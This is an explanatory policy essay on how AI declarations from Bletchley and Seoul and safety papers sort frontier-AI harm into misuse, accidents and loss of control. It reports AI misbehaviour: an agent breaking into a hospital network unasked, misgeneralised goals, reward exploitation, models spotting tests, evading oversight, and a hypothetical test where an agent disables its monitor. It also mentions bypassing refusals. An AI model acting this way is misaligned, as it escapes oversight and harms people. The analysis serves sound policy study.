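# Deliberate and unintentional harm from frontier AI: how international declarations classify misuse and accident risks

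## Deliberate and unintended harm: the terms

Since 2023, governments have issued several joint statements about the dangers of the most capable AI systems. These statements usually divide serious harm into harm that someone uses an AI system to cause and harm that nobody intended.

A hospital's computer network might go down because a criminal gang used an AI model to break in and demand a ransom. It might also go down because a company gave an AI system a harmless task, such as collecting published waiting times, and the system reached a login page, broke through it unasked and damaged the network. In both cases, the hospital loses the same records and cancels the same operations. The only difference is whether anyone intended the harm, which affects who is blamed, who could have prevented it, and which paragraph of an international declaration covers it, if any does.

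### What the words mean

Both versions involve frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government's October 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI* defines these as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The category therefore changes as models improve. In 2023 it included the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, but a model that qualified then may not qualify three years later.

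The second version also requires an AI agent, which works towards a goal through a long series of steps, such as browsing websites, sending emails or creating files, with little or no human oversight. A chatbot without tools can only reply, so somebody would have had to act on its advice to break into the hospital. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with input from over 100 experts, points out that agents' failures can do more damage because people have fewer chances to step in.

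Misuse, which some texts call "malicious use", is when a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a narrower definition, in which the user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Unlike the broader definition, this one, read literally, excludes cases where the developer also wants the harm.

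Unintended harm is harm that neither the developer nor the user meant to cause, and "accident" means the same here. The UK government glossary also uses intent to separate disinformation, which people spread to deceive, from misinformation, which is also false but spreads without harmful intent.

Terms that look neutral can also imply intent. Bengio and colleagues define a cyberattack as "a malicious attempt" to gain access to a computer system, network or device. The gang's break-in fits this definition, but the agent's fits only if software can be malicious, and most governments would not want to settle that question through a glossary definition.

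### Two kinds of unintended harm

"Unintended" covers two different situations. In one, the system does its task badly. It invents a precedent for a legal brief, writes buggy code or gives misleading medical advice. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a power grid without the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and burns it out. This is unreliability, and making the system more capable generally reduces it.

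In the other case, called misalignment, a capable model pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate well, but it had learned the wrong goal. Greater capability does not fix this problem and may make it worse. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit unwanted behaviour that the training process rewards by mistake.

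Loss of control is an extreme outcome of misalignment, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Misalignment is a trait of a system and does not automatically lead to this outcome. According to the UK government, a system that actively reduces human control needs both a disposition to do so and the capability to succeed against countermeasures. Bengio and colleagues add a third condition, a setting that gives the system enough access and opportunity. People can also lose control gradually, even if no system resists them, by handing over one decision after another until taking them back becomes too difficult.

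The hospital agent was competent enough to break in, but if its operator can notice the break-in and switch the agent off, nobody has lost control in the strict sense. The case falls between incompetence and loss of control, and some official categories have no obvious place for it. When the UK government introduced its AI Safety Summit in September 2023, it named misuse and loss of control as the two risks to focus on. It did not list ordinary unreliability, and an agent that is competent but can be stopped fits neither risk neatly.

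Authors also disagree about how to group these cases. Bengio and colleagues put unreliability and loss of control together under "malfunctions". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "accident" only for harm that occurs without any human or machine realising the consequences, and puts misalignment under a separate heading. Readers of a policy text therefore have to check what its drafters meant by "accident".

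### Where the distinction came from

The distinction between deliberate and unintended harm predates the declarations, and it began as something like a division of labour among researchers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) covers accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poor design. In an accident, a designer builds a system for a particular goal and gets harmful results that nobody expected.

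They classified accidents by where the design went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- The designer may reward the wrong thing. A robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess can simply disable its own vision.
- The designer may know the right goal but find it too expensive to check often. The robot then has to guess which stray objects belong to someone, and may treat a lost phone like a sweet wrapper.
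- The goal may be right and the trouble may come from learning, as when the robot experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) covers deliberate harm in only one bullet point and a footnote. It calls such harm "abuse" and lists it among related problems that other people were studying. Its example, a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" system to break into a website, is similar to the first hospital case. The paper distinguishes abuse from "security", where the AI system is the target of the attack, as when a criminal fools a face recognition system.

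This way of classifying accidents has drawn criticism because it starts from the designer's goal and follows the design process, while real deployments are messier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the 2016 problems with real-world cases to look for aspects that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) drew on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors included Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had also co-written the 2016 paper. They focused on intentional harm, which they thought had received less attention than the unintended harm covered by the AI safety literature. They defined malicious use "loosely", as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They forecast that AI would make existing attacks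 cheaper, make new ones possible, and make attacks in general better targeted and harder to trace. They left out dangers with no malicious party, such as competitors cutting corners on safety to stay ahead, which later writers call structural risk.

Both papers are now history, and one detail shows their age. The hackers in their examples train machines of their own. A hacker today can use a general-purpose model that a company trained for other purposes. That puts a developer between the attacker and the tool, and much of what governments now ask for on misuse depends on the developer being there. (With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, the developer's hold is far weaker after release.)

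The meaning of "safety" has also changed. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues treated "AI safety" as another name for reducing accident risk. In their 2026 glossary, Bengio and colleagues define a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction.

### Why governments sort by intent

A government should care about intent even when the hospital's loss is the same either way, mostly because intent is a decent guide to who can prevent the harm, and with what. Shah and colleagues say they group risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent because defences against bad human actors differ a great deal from defences against bad AI actors.

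Misuse involves a human adversary who will keep trying, and the developer's job is to keep that person away from the dangerous capability. The developer can restrict the riskiest functions to vetted users, guard the model against theft, train it to refuse harmful requests, and watch for suspicious activity. The state can also enforce existing laws. Breaking into a hospital's network to extort money, for example, was a crime before frontier AI, and police can pursue the offenders without a new theory of how AI systems behave.

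Hardly any of these measures would help with the agent. Vetting users does nothing because the company was a legitimate customer, and neither does training the model to refuse harmful requests, since the request was harmless. There may be someone to sue, but there is no plotter to arrest or deter. Testing before release might have helped, as might better alignment (training that brings a model's behaviour into line with what people intend), tighter limits on what the agent could reach, and a dependable way to shut it down. Nearly all of that is the responsibility of the developer and the company running the agent.

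For plain mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend more capable systems, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, automatic checks on an AI system's actions, and release in stages. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because standard safety engineering already works well against human error. This is reasonable, but it assumes that developers practise safety engineering. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that AI development often follows the "move fast and break things" habits of consumer software, where failures are inconvenient rather than catastrophic.

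Intent also changes what a tester has to look for. In misuse, the human supplies the bad intent, so the tester mainly looks at capability, meaning what the model is able to do. If the model cannot help anyone break into a network, Shah and colleagues see no need for further safeguards against that misuse. With misalignment, the tester must also look at propensity, meaning what the model tends to do when nobody has told it to do harm. Propensity is harder to measure than capability, and the difficulty has been growing because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

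Types of harm and types of remedy match only loosely. DeepMind's plans include monitoring and access control for both misuse and misalignment. The same capability often underlies both kinds of harm too. The UK government discussed hacking ability under misuse and also as an ability that could help a system escape human control. A model that cannot break into a hospital network cannot do so for a criminal or on its own initiative.

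Reducing one kind of risk can also increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that faithfully does what its user wants will also do so for a user with terrible aims. The two argue that alignment can in principle avoid adding to misuse risk, with help from robustness, control methods and especially good governance. But if they are right, a government that pressed developers for alignment alone could make the gang's attack easier while making the agent's break-in less likely. Sorting harms by intent is still useful for assigning jobs, provided nobody assumes that each job can be done in isolation or that every case belongs to only one kind.

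### Declarations, codes, laws and reports

How much these categories matter depends on the kind of document that contains them. The Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions* describes a declaration as a generally non-binding instrument that sets out international principles and may have political or moral force. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often deliberately choose the word "declaration" to show that they want to declare aspirations rather than create binding obligations.

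Whether a declaration is legally binding depends on what the parties intended, not on its title alone. The 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong was a treaty. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding at first, but the United Nations cites it as a case where custom later changed that. A government that endorses an ordinary political declaration on AI misuse and then does nothing has broken no law, though other governments can cite the declaration against it.

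A code of practice is more specific than a declaration and usually addresses companies. Companies that sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI commit to tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents to the EU AI Office. Bengio and colleagues class that code as non-binding, although it accompanies a law. A law applies to companies whether or not they agree to it, and an authority can enforce it. Vague definitions therefore cause far more trouble in a statute than in a declaration, because a company may need to know whether a duty to prevent misuse also covers an agent that nobody misused.

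The scientific report by Bengio and colleagues assesses evidence and, like any scientific report, commits nobody to anything. It makes no specific policy recommendations and does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported the work. Its influence comes from categories and findings that the drafters of other texts can borrow.

The main texts from 2023 to late 2026 mix all of these forms:

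- **October 2023:** the G7 code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI
- **November 2023:** the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI Safety Summit, in the United Kingdom
- **May 2024:** the Seoul summit's ministerial statement and the companies' safety commitments
- **2024 and 2025:** the European Union's AI Act, followed by its code of practice
- **January 2025 and February 2026:** the first two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*
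- **February 2025 and 2026:** the declarations of the Paris and New Delhi summits, which belong with the United Nations' texts as the ones with the widest membership
- **Late 2026:** the declarations that followed that year's incidents with AI agents

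## The Bletchley Declaration (2023)

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a joint statement about frontier AI at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK convened at Bletchley Park. The UK published the statement as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, the governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The wording changed in the weeks before the summit, and some of the changes affect which harms the declaration covers.

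### From the scoping paper to the leaked draft

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, first published on 25 September 2023, defined AI safety broadly as preventing and mitigating harms from AI. These harms "could be deliberate or accidental" and could be physical, psychological or economic, among other types.

The government then chose a much narrower scope for the summit, covering two categories of risk. The first was misuse, where a bad actor uses new AI capabilities to carry out biological attacks or cyberattacks, develop dangerous technologies or interfere with critical systems. The second was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to align with their values and intentions. Of the accidental harms in the definition, only this rather unusual kind remained. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to domestic policy and to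 existing bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, because it did not want to duplicate their work.

Three weeks later, the UK circulated a draft declaration to the countries attending. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable...*, quoted a version dated 16 October. Its main sentences are recognisable in the final text, with some telling edits:

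| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks arise from" them | "Substantial risks may arise from" them |
| What "control" means | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Source of catastrophic harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
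| Narrow AI covered | Systems that "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | Systems that "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |

Most of these edits soften the tone, but the edit about control also changes the meaning. The draft described AI systems that pursue influence, while the final text describes people who fail to get the behaviour they intended, regardless of what the system may be "seeking".

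This makes the final text broader in one way. The phrase "issues of control" fits the agent that broke into the hospital's network quite well, whereas the draft would have fitted it badly because the agent was not seeking influence.

The final text is also narrower because the drafters added the word "unintended". In its October discussion paper, the UK government pointed out that an AI system might reduce human control because a bad actor told it to, for instance by giving it the goal of preserving itself. It also noted that some people regard advanced AI as humanity's natural successor. A system acting on such instructions would have been an issue of control under the draft, but it can only be misuse under the final text.

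The most likely reason for the rewrite is that 28 governments could not agree that AI systems might seek power, but this is a guess. Even the UK's own discussion paper called the idea controversial, with experts disagreeing about how likely it was and when it might happen.

### What the discussion paper added

The UK published that paper on 25 October, a week before the summit. It divided the risks into misuse, loss of control and societal harms, the last of which the scoping paper had set aside.

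Societal harms included disruption to jobs, biased decisions and a worsening information environment. The UK government used intent to distinguish the last of these from misuse, just as its glossary separates misinformation from disinformation. The same false story could therefore be classed as a societal harm or as misuse, depending on who spread it and why.

The paper also described discrimination caused by a biased model as "a kind of alignment problem", because the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. On this view, many everyday failures count as misalignment, and societal harm becomes hard to separate from loss of control. The government gave medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients as an example of misaligned systems already in use.

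The evidence for putting cyber and biological misuse first was uneven in 2023. The government could cite criminals who already used AI to impersonate trusted contacts and write persuasive phishing messages, and forum users who claimed that ChatGPT helped them rewrite malware. But it judged that the models of the time gave cyber criminals limited help, because their answers were often wrong or useless. Experts disagreed about the size of the biological risk, and studies had not yet tested whether a model offered more than an ordinary web search. The case for prioritizing biological misuse rested mostly on what later models might do.

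A longer list was available. In *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which accompanied the discussion paper, the Government Office for Science drew on more than 50 experts and sorted future risks into eight categories:

- new capabilities for malicious actors
- misapplication by someone with no malice
- poor performance in a model's intended use, such as biased decisions
- unintended outcomes when AI systems interact with each other
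- effects that arise from contact with social, political and economic systems
- loss of human control, followed by harmful actions from an autonomous model
- overreliance that people cannot later undo
- public concern that keeps society from enjoying AI's benefits

Only the first is misuse, and only the sixth is plainly loss of control, although overreliance comes close. The second is the hardest to classify by intent. A clinic that uses a general chatbot in good faith to set drug doses has used the model wrongly, but has not "misused" it in the sense that governments adopted. Calling the result misalignment also seems wrong, because the system may have behaved as its developers expected.

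### The roundtables

On 1 November, delegates discussed frontier risks at four roundtables, and the UK published the conclusions as *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023). The discussions probably had little effect on the declaration, since countries agreed to it the same day and, according to Milligan and Deutsch, officials had hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. The discussions are more useful as a guide to what participants thought the categories meant.

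The misuse group, chaired by Canada's François-Philippe Champagne, covered biosecurity and cybersecurity. It concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. The group expected the risk to grow as models became more capable and easier to get.

The group on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's Josephine Teo, was even less worried about current systems. It said these systems needed human prompting, generally failed to plan towards a goal over time, and could do little in the real world. That was a fair description of GPT-4, but not of the agents behind the incidents of 2026. The group found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems. It thought that restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, potentially even a pause, might be suitable,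 but the declaration proposed neither.

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a group on unpredictable leaps in capability, a topic unrelated to intent. A model may gain an ability its developers did not foresee, which could help a criminal or make a misaligned system more dangerous. The group was particularly worried about open models, which nobody can withdraw once a dangerous capability is discovered.

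The declaration attributes the issues of misuse and control partly to frontier capabilities that "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". It treats leaps in capability as part of the explanation for both kinds of harm rather than as a third kind. This was probably the right choice, because surprise makes both harms harder to prevent, and a separate category would count the same danger twice.

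The fourth group, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, discussed how frontier AI was entering society. It called the societal risks of known frontier AI "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The group on loss of control, the risk people usually call existential, used the word much more cautiously.

In the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the UK also recorded a suggestion that safety policy should consider ordinary failure, or "the propensity for accidents and mistakes". Governments could set standards for how often a machine may fail or surprise its users, measured in a way that others can reproduce. Participants also suggested an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. Both ideas would apply to the power-grid agent that burns out a transmission line. However, the UK listed misuse, loss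 of control and leaps in capability as the harms participants found "particularly pressing".

### The frontier paragraph, sentence by sentence

The declaration's fourth paragraph matters most here. It opens with much the same definition of frontier AI as the UK's discussion paper, but also includes relevant narrow systems whose capabilities could cause harm. A specialised tool for designing proteins might therefore qualify.

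The Bletchley Declaration attributes risk to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase later reused in the EU's AI Act. These two categories do not cover every harm, because the second includes only those unintended harms that involve control.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) defines accidents more broadly than the Declaration's "issues of control", and the power-grid agent would fall within its definition. That agent does not obviously raise an "issue of control", because it did the job it was given but lacked a fact. The hospital agent does raise one, since it did something its operator never wanted. "Issues of control" is also a looser phrase than the scoping paper's "loss of control", so the hospital agent can fit even if its operator can switch it off.

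The text of the Declaration suggests that "alignment with human intent" covers only some unintended failures. The governments dealt with bias in a different paragraph, and they wrote that serious harm stems from the models' "most significant capabilities". That wording fits harm from what a model can do much better than harm from what it gets wrong. An invented drug dose can kill a patient unintentionally, but it would be odd to attribute the death to a significant capability. The phrase could be read more broadly to cover almost every failure, since nobody intends a burnt-out power line, and the UK had called bias a kind of alignment problem only a week earlier.

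In the fourth sentence, the governments said they were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". Cyber and biological dangers came under misuse in the UK's scoping paper and at the roundtables, but "such risks" here refers to both misuse and issues of control. Read literally, the sentence covers both a criminal who uses an AI system to break into a network and an AI system that does so on its own initiative. It would also cover a system that used laboratory equipment to make something hazardous that nobody had requested. The UK government reported in 2023 that language models could already direct laboratory robots.

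The drafters probably did not mean to say this. The UK's papers discussed biological danger almost entirely in terms of weapons, and the double reference may just come from fitting several ideas into one sentence. But governments agreed to the wording, so anyone worried about unintended cyber harm can cite it. The US executive order of 30 October 2023, since revoked, listed similar dangers and was especially strict on biology. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* explains that the order set a lower computing threshold for mandatory reporting of models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

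The same sentence ends with disinformation, listed among the risks that frontier AI "may amplify". The verb implies that the danger exists without AI and that AI makes it bigger. The UK's glossary defines disinformation as deliberate, so the declaration could have classed it as misuse. Instead, the declaration gives it a separate clause, and later encourages developers to be open about their plans to prevent "misuse and issues of control, and the amplification of other risks". This makes amplification a third category, with no particular connection to intent.

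The warning about harm "either deliberate or unintentional" is in the fifth sentence. On its own, this sentence is the broadest in the paragraph because it does not mention control. A government that wanted the declaration to cover accidents in general would do best to rely on it, although its phrase about significant capabilities could limit that reading. In the last sentence, the governments concluded that understanding these risks was "especially urgent" because AI was changing fast and investment was accelerating.

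The Bletchley Declaration lists bias, privacy and fairness in the paragraph before the one on frontier AI, along with human rights, transparency, accountability and "appropriate human oversight". The governments also noted unforeseen risks from AI that manipulates content or generates deceptive content. They called all of these issues "critically important" and affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing them.

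For everyday harms, the governments mostly welcomed work that others were already doing, while for frontier risks they resolved to "intensify and sustain" their own cooperation and set out an agenda. The Bletchley Declaration also separates human oversight from control, which engineers might treat as one problem. Checking an automated decision about benefits is human oversight, which belongs to the Declaration's earlier paragraph, while trying to restrain a frontier model is an issue of control.

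### Who agreed, and to what

The 28 countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Kenya, along with the UK and several EU members. New Zealand joined in October 2024. CSIS counted nine participants, including China, that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, the main existing forums for such discussions. China's participation alongside the United States was probably the summit's main diplomatic achievement.

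The wide membership also affected what participants could comfortably discuss. In a CSIS commentary, Michael Frank observed that the cybersecurity discussion seemed limited to threats from non-state actors, while many people working on AI and cybersecurity in Washington worried most about China. An argument about state hacking would have undermined a meeting meant to set aside US-China rivalry. The scoping paper had likewise referred to combating misuse "by non-state actors". The declaration has no such limit, so "intentional misuse" can cover government hackers as well as criminal gangs. Participants could agree to the term without acknowledging this.

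Nearly all of the governments represented had already renounced biological weapons, so they gave up little by condemning AI-assisted ones. Frank thought biosecurity would be easier because every country there had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but Israel was represented and was not a party.

The declaration's agenda has two parts. First, countries would identify AI safety risks of shared concern and build a scientific understanding of them. Second, they would develop their own risk-based policies, with better evaluation methods, tools for safety testing and more public-sector expertise. They also promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. The text contains no deadlines, severe-risk thresholds or penalties. A Fortune article (2023) described it as mostly "a pretty good snapshot" of how the countries then understood AI's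 promises and risks.

Under the declaration, companies that develop frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and other appropriate measures. The governments also encouraged these companies, and everyone else involved, to provide "context-appropriate" transparency, a standard that a company could meet by disclosing very little.

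The Bletchley Declaration prescribes testing, evaluation and transparency for both deliberate and unintentional harm. The usual reason for sorting risks by intent is that the two kinds need different defences, but the declaration does not assign anyone different work for each.

The governments also left one another free to classify risks differently. They wrote that their approach to regulation could include "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". So the declaration, the most prominent international statement of the distinction between misuse and problems of control, does not require any country to use that distinction.

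Some firmer steps came outside the declaration. On 2 November, a number of countries and companies agreed on a plan for state-led testing of new models before release, and the countries present backed a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. According to the UK government, several participants also suggested that companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis.

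### Was the scope too narrow?

Soon after the UK announced the summit, critics objected to its scope. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which feared that attention to frontier AI "risks overlooking many other important AI harms, challenges and solutions". Jack Stilgoe of University College London proposed other priorities, including election misinformation, deepfake abuse, privacy and labour rights.

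More than 100 organisations and individuals made the case more angrily in an open letter on 30 October. As Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, the signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and large trade union federations. They described a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote existential risks, while people were already being fired by algorithms or unfairly profiled for loans because of their postcode.

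These examples also show a weakness in sorting harm by intent. An employer who lets software choose whom to dismiss is using it deliberately, and the software may work exactly as designed. The harm to the dismissed worker is neither misuse, as the UK used the word, nor a loss of control. Adding more items to the frontier paragraph would not have solved this, because the harm comes from a legitimate customer using the product as intended.

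US Vice President Kamala Harris took up a similar theme in London on the first day of the summit. CSIS quoted her asking, of an older person who loses a healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, "is that not existential for him?" This harm is unintended in the ordinary sense, because the algorithm malfunctions, but the Declaration's phrase "issues of control" describes it poorly. According to a White House official's summary in The American Presidency Project (2023), the speech aimed partly to urge other countries to address "the full spectrum of risk", including bias and discrimination.

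Critics also argued that the narrow scope served the leading AI companies. Infosecurity Magazine traced the term "frontier AI" to a July 2023 OpenAI paper, after which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI adopted it for their joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute called "frontier model" a moving target that kept existing models out of regulation.

Strait's objection applies more strongly to the companies' definition than to the governments'. The Forum defined frontier models as those that *exceed* the most advanced existing ones, which would exclude everything already on sale. The UK's definition and the one in the declaration cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, which includes the best current products. This wording still excludes older and weaker systems, including most of the software that decides on loans and benefits.

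The UK's own papers lend some support to the wider suspicion. In Annex A, the Government Office for Science observed that many experts who claimed artificial general intelligence was imminent had a commercial interest in it. It added that companies had clear incentives to maintain interest in their technology, and that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones would be inefficient. But a company hoping to escape scrutiny would have had little reason to welcome talk of pauses or of models that must be proved safe before release. The declaration's weak demands on developers are stronger evidence for the critics' view than its choice of risks.

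Defenders of the summit argued that frontier risks needed their own forum. UK officials pointed out that existing forums either focused on other parts of AI governance or consisted of advanced economies. None had brought China, the United States and a range of developing countries together to discuss the most capable models. The UK government said it did not mean to minimise societal risks, and both the declaration and the fourth roundtable covered them. The chair's summary also said that work on frontier risks does not exclude work on existing harms.

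This is a fairly convincing defence of the declaration's text, since a two-day meeting has to leave something out, and cooperation between rivals on catastrophic risks was both scarce and worth having. It is less convincing on whether anyone was dealing with the harms left out. The government had pointed to its white paper on AI regulation, but Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, replied that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes". The defence also doesn't address the complaint about who was invited. Most of the civil society groups that came to London for the summit were not invited to Bletchley Park and met at the British Library instead.

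## The Seoul statement and company commitments (2024)

At Bletchley Park, governments named two kinds of danger from frontier AI but did not say how to tell when a model had become dangerous. They returned to that problem six months later at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by South Korea and the UK. On 21 May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits on the risk they would accept from their own models. The next day, ministers issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), in which they said a model could pose "severe risks" by helping people get chemical or biological weapons or by evading human oversight.

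### Who signed

The statement opens by listing its signatories, 27 countries and the European Union. China is not among them, although its representatives attended in person and joined that day's discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. Brazil, which had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, is also absent from the list. New Zealand signed in Seoul five months before it joined the Bletchley Declaration.

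Other accounts can mislead readers about who signed. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024) refers to "28 countries and international organizations", which is correct only if the EU is the twenty-eighth. Bletchley also had 28 countries, plus the EU, so readers could easily assume that the same group signed again. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* lists two smaller agreements from the summit's first day, the Seoul Declaration and a statement of intent on safety science, each signed by ten countries and the EU. China signed neither. The Chinese signatory at Seoul was a company, Zhipu.ai, which joined the corporate commitments.

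### Two tests for severe risk

Paragraph 1.3 covers misuse. The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's capability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. Paragraph 1.4 covers control. The concern is a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for instance by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission.

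Each paragraph describes what an evaluator should look for, which the Bletchley Declaration's phrases "intentional misuse" and "issues of control" did not. The paragraphs are not quite tests, though, because the ministers gave no measurements.

The word "propensity" appears only in the paragraph on control because misuse requires a person who intends harm as well as a capable model. In a loss of control, there may be no such person, so the risk also depends on how the model tends to behave. Two models that are equally able to deceive their operators can pose very different risks if only one tends to do it.

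In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), made a similar distinction from a developer's perspective. He linked misuse to the safeguards that developers build and test, and loss of control to how carefully they train a model, how well they can inspect its internal workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

The distinction is not entirely clean, because a model's tendencies also affect misuse. One example is a model's trained tendency to refuse questions about nerve agents. The ministers addressed this by asking about risks "without appropriate mitigations". Refusal is a mitigation, so testers set it aside and assess what the model could do for someone who got past it. This is sensible because people do get past refusals, either with trick prompts or by retraining an open-weight model. Paragraph 1.2, which lists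 general criteria for assessing any frontier model, also includes "propensities".

In 2023, the UK government reasoned that a system needs both the disposition and the capability to reduce human control. Paragraph 1.4 of the Seoul statement uses "or", so either is enough to raise concern. A model that could evade oversight qualifies even if it has never tried, and so does one that repeatedly tries and fails. This is the better rule for a warning sign, since tendencies are hard to measure and a model that fails may have a more capable successor.

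### One example of each test

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, a model reaches the second of three tiers for CBRN risk if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" assistance is help that the novices would have lacked with only the tools available in 2021.

To apply this threshold, an evaluator could recruit 200 people with basic training in biology and give them a harmless task that needs the same skills as making a pathogen. Half use the model with its refusals switched off, and half use only what was available in 2021. If 30 people succeed in the first group and 10 in the second, the model has raised the success rate from 10% to 30%. The evaluator has to judge whether 20 percentage points is "meaningful", because the framework has no figure for it. OpenAI treats any one-off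 result as a lower bound, because other people may find better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

The fixed date matters because if evaluators compared each model only with the one before it, every model might add too little help to cross the threshold, however much help had accumulated.

A propensity test checks whether an agent does something harmful without being told to. Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to speed up a slow program on a server where a monitor records everything the agent does. The monitor is partly responsible for the slowdown, and the agent has enough access to switch it off, but the instructions don't mention it. The evaluator runs the task 1,000 times, varying the details, and counts how often the agent disables the monitor. To turn this into a capability test, the evaluator would add one instruction telling the agent to switch off the monitor without anyone noticing.

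The result is harder to interpret than the novices' scores. If the agent leaves the monitor alone in all 1,000 runs, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate of interference is below about 0.3%. A company that runs the agent on a million similar tasks could still face up to about 3,000 incidents. This estimate also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in use as in the test, and models are getting better at distinguishing the two. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

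Partly for this reason, companies also rely on capability when assessing loss-of-control risks. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control mostly describe what a model can do, such as exploiting gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so". In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and, separately, that severe misalignment was unlikely. The first argument is stronger, because a model that cannot evade oversight is safe in this respect whatever its tendencies. But it weakens as models improve, which makes the evidence about propensity more important.

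### Why the misuse test covers only some weapons

The Bletchley Declaration listed cybersecurity first among its domains of concern. The Seoul ministerial statement does not contain the word "cyber". Its closest phrase, "malicious adversarial attacks", concerns a model's own robustness. The statement also omits nuclear and radiological weapons, and it mentions accidents only once, as something AI might protect people from. The companies mentioned cybersecurity only as an investment to protect their unreleased models from theft and insider threats.

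The criminal gang's use of AI to shut down a hospital's network would therefore meet neither of the named tests. The agent that broke in unasked fits paragraph 1.4 only if a login page on someone else's network counts as human oversight of the agent, which is an implausible reading. Ministers could still call either risk severe, since they gave examples rather than a closed list. They also acknowledged a general need to prevent "the misuse or misalignment" of models with advanced agentic capabilities.

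The ministers did not explain why they left cyber out. One plausible reason is that international law already covered chemical and biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, both cited in paragraph 1.3, ban member states from developing or possessing such weapons. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 and also cited there, forbids all states from supporting non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery, and requires national laws against such activity. The Seoul wording about non-state actors and "means of delivery" closely follows the resolution. Ministers could treat AI assistance as a new route to something already illegal, without negotiating a new prohibition. Including cyber would have been much more awkward because many governments carry out hacking themselves.

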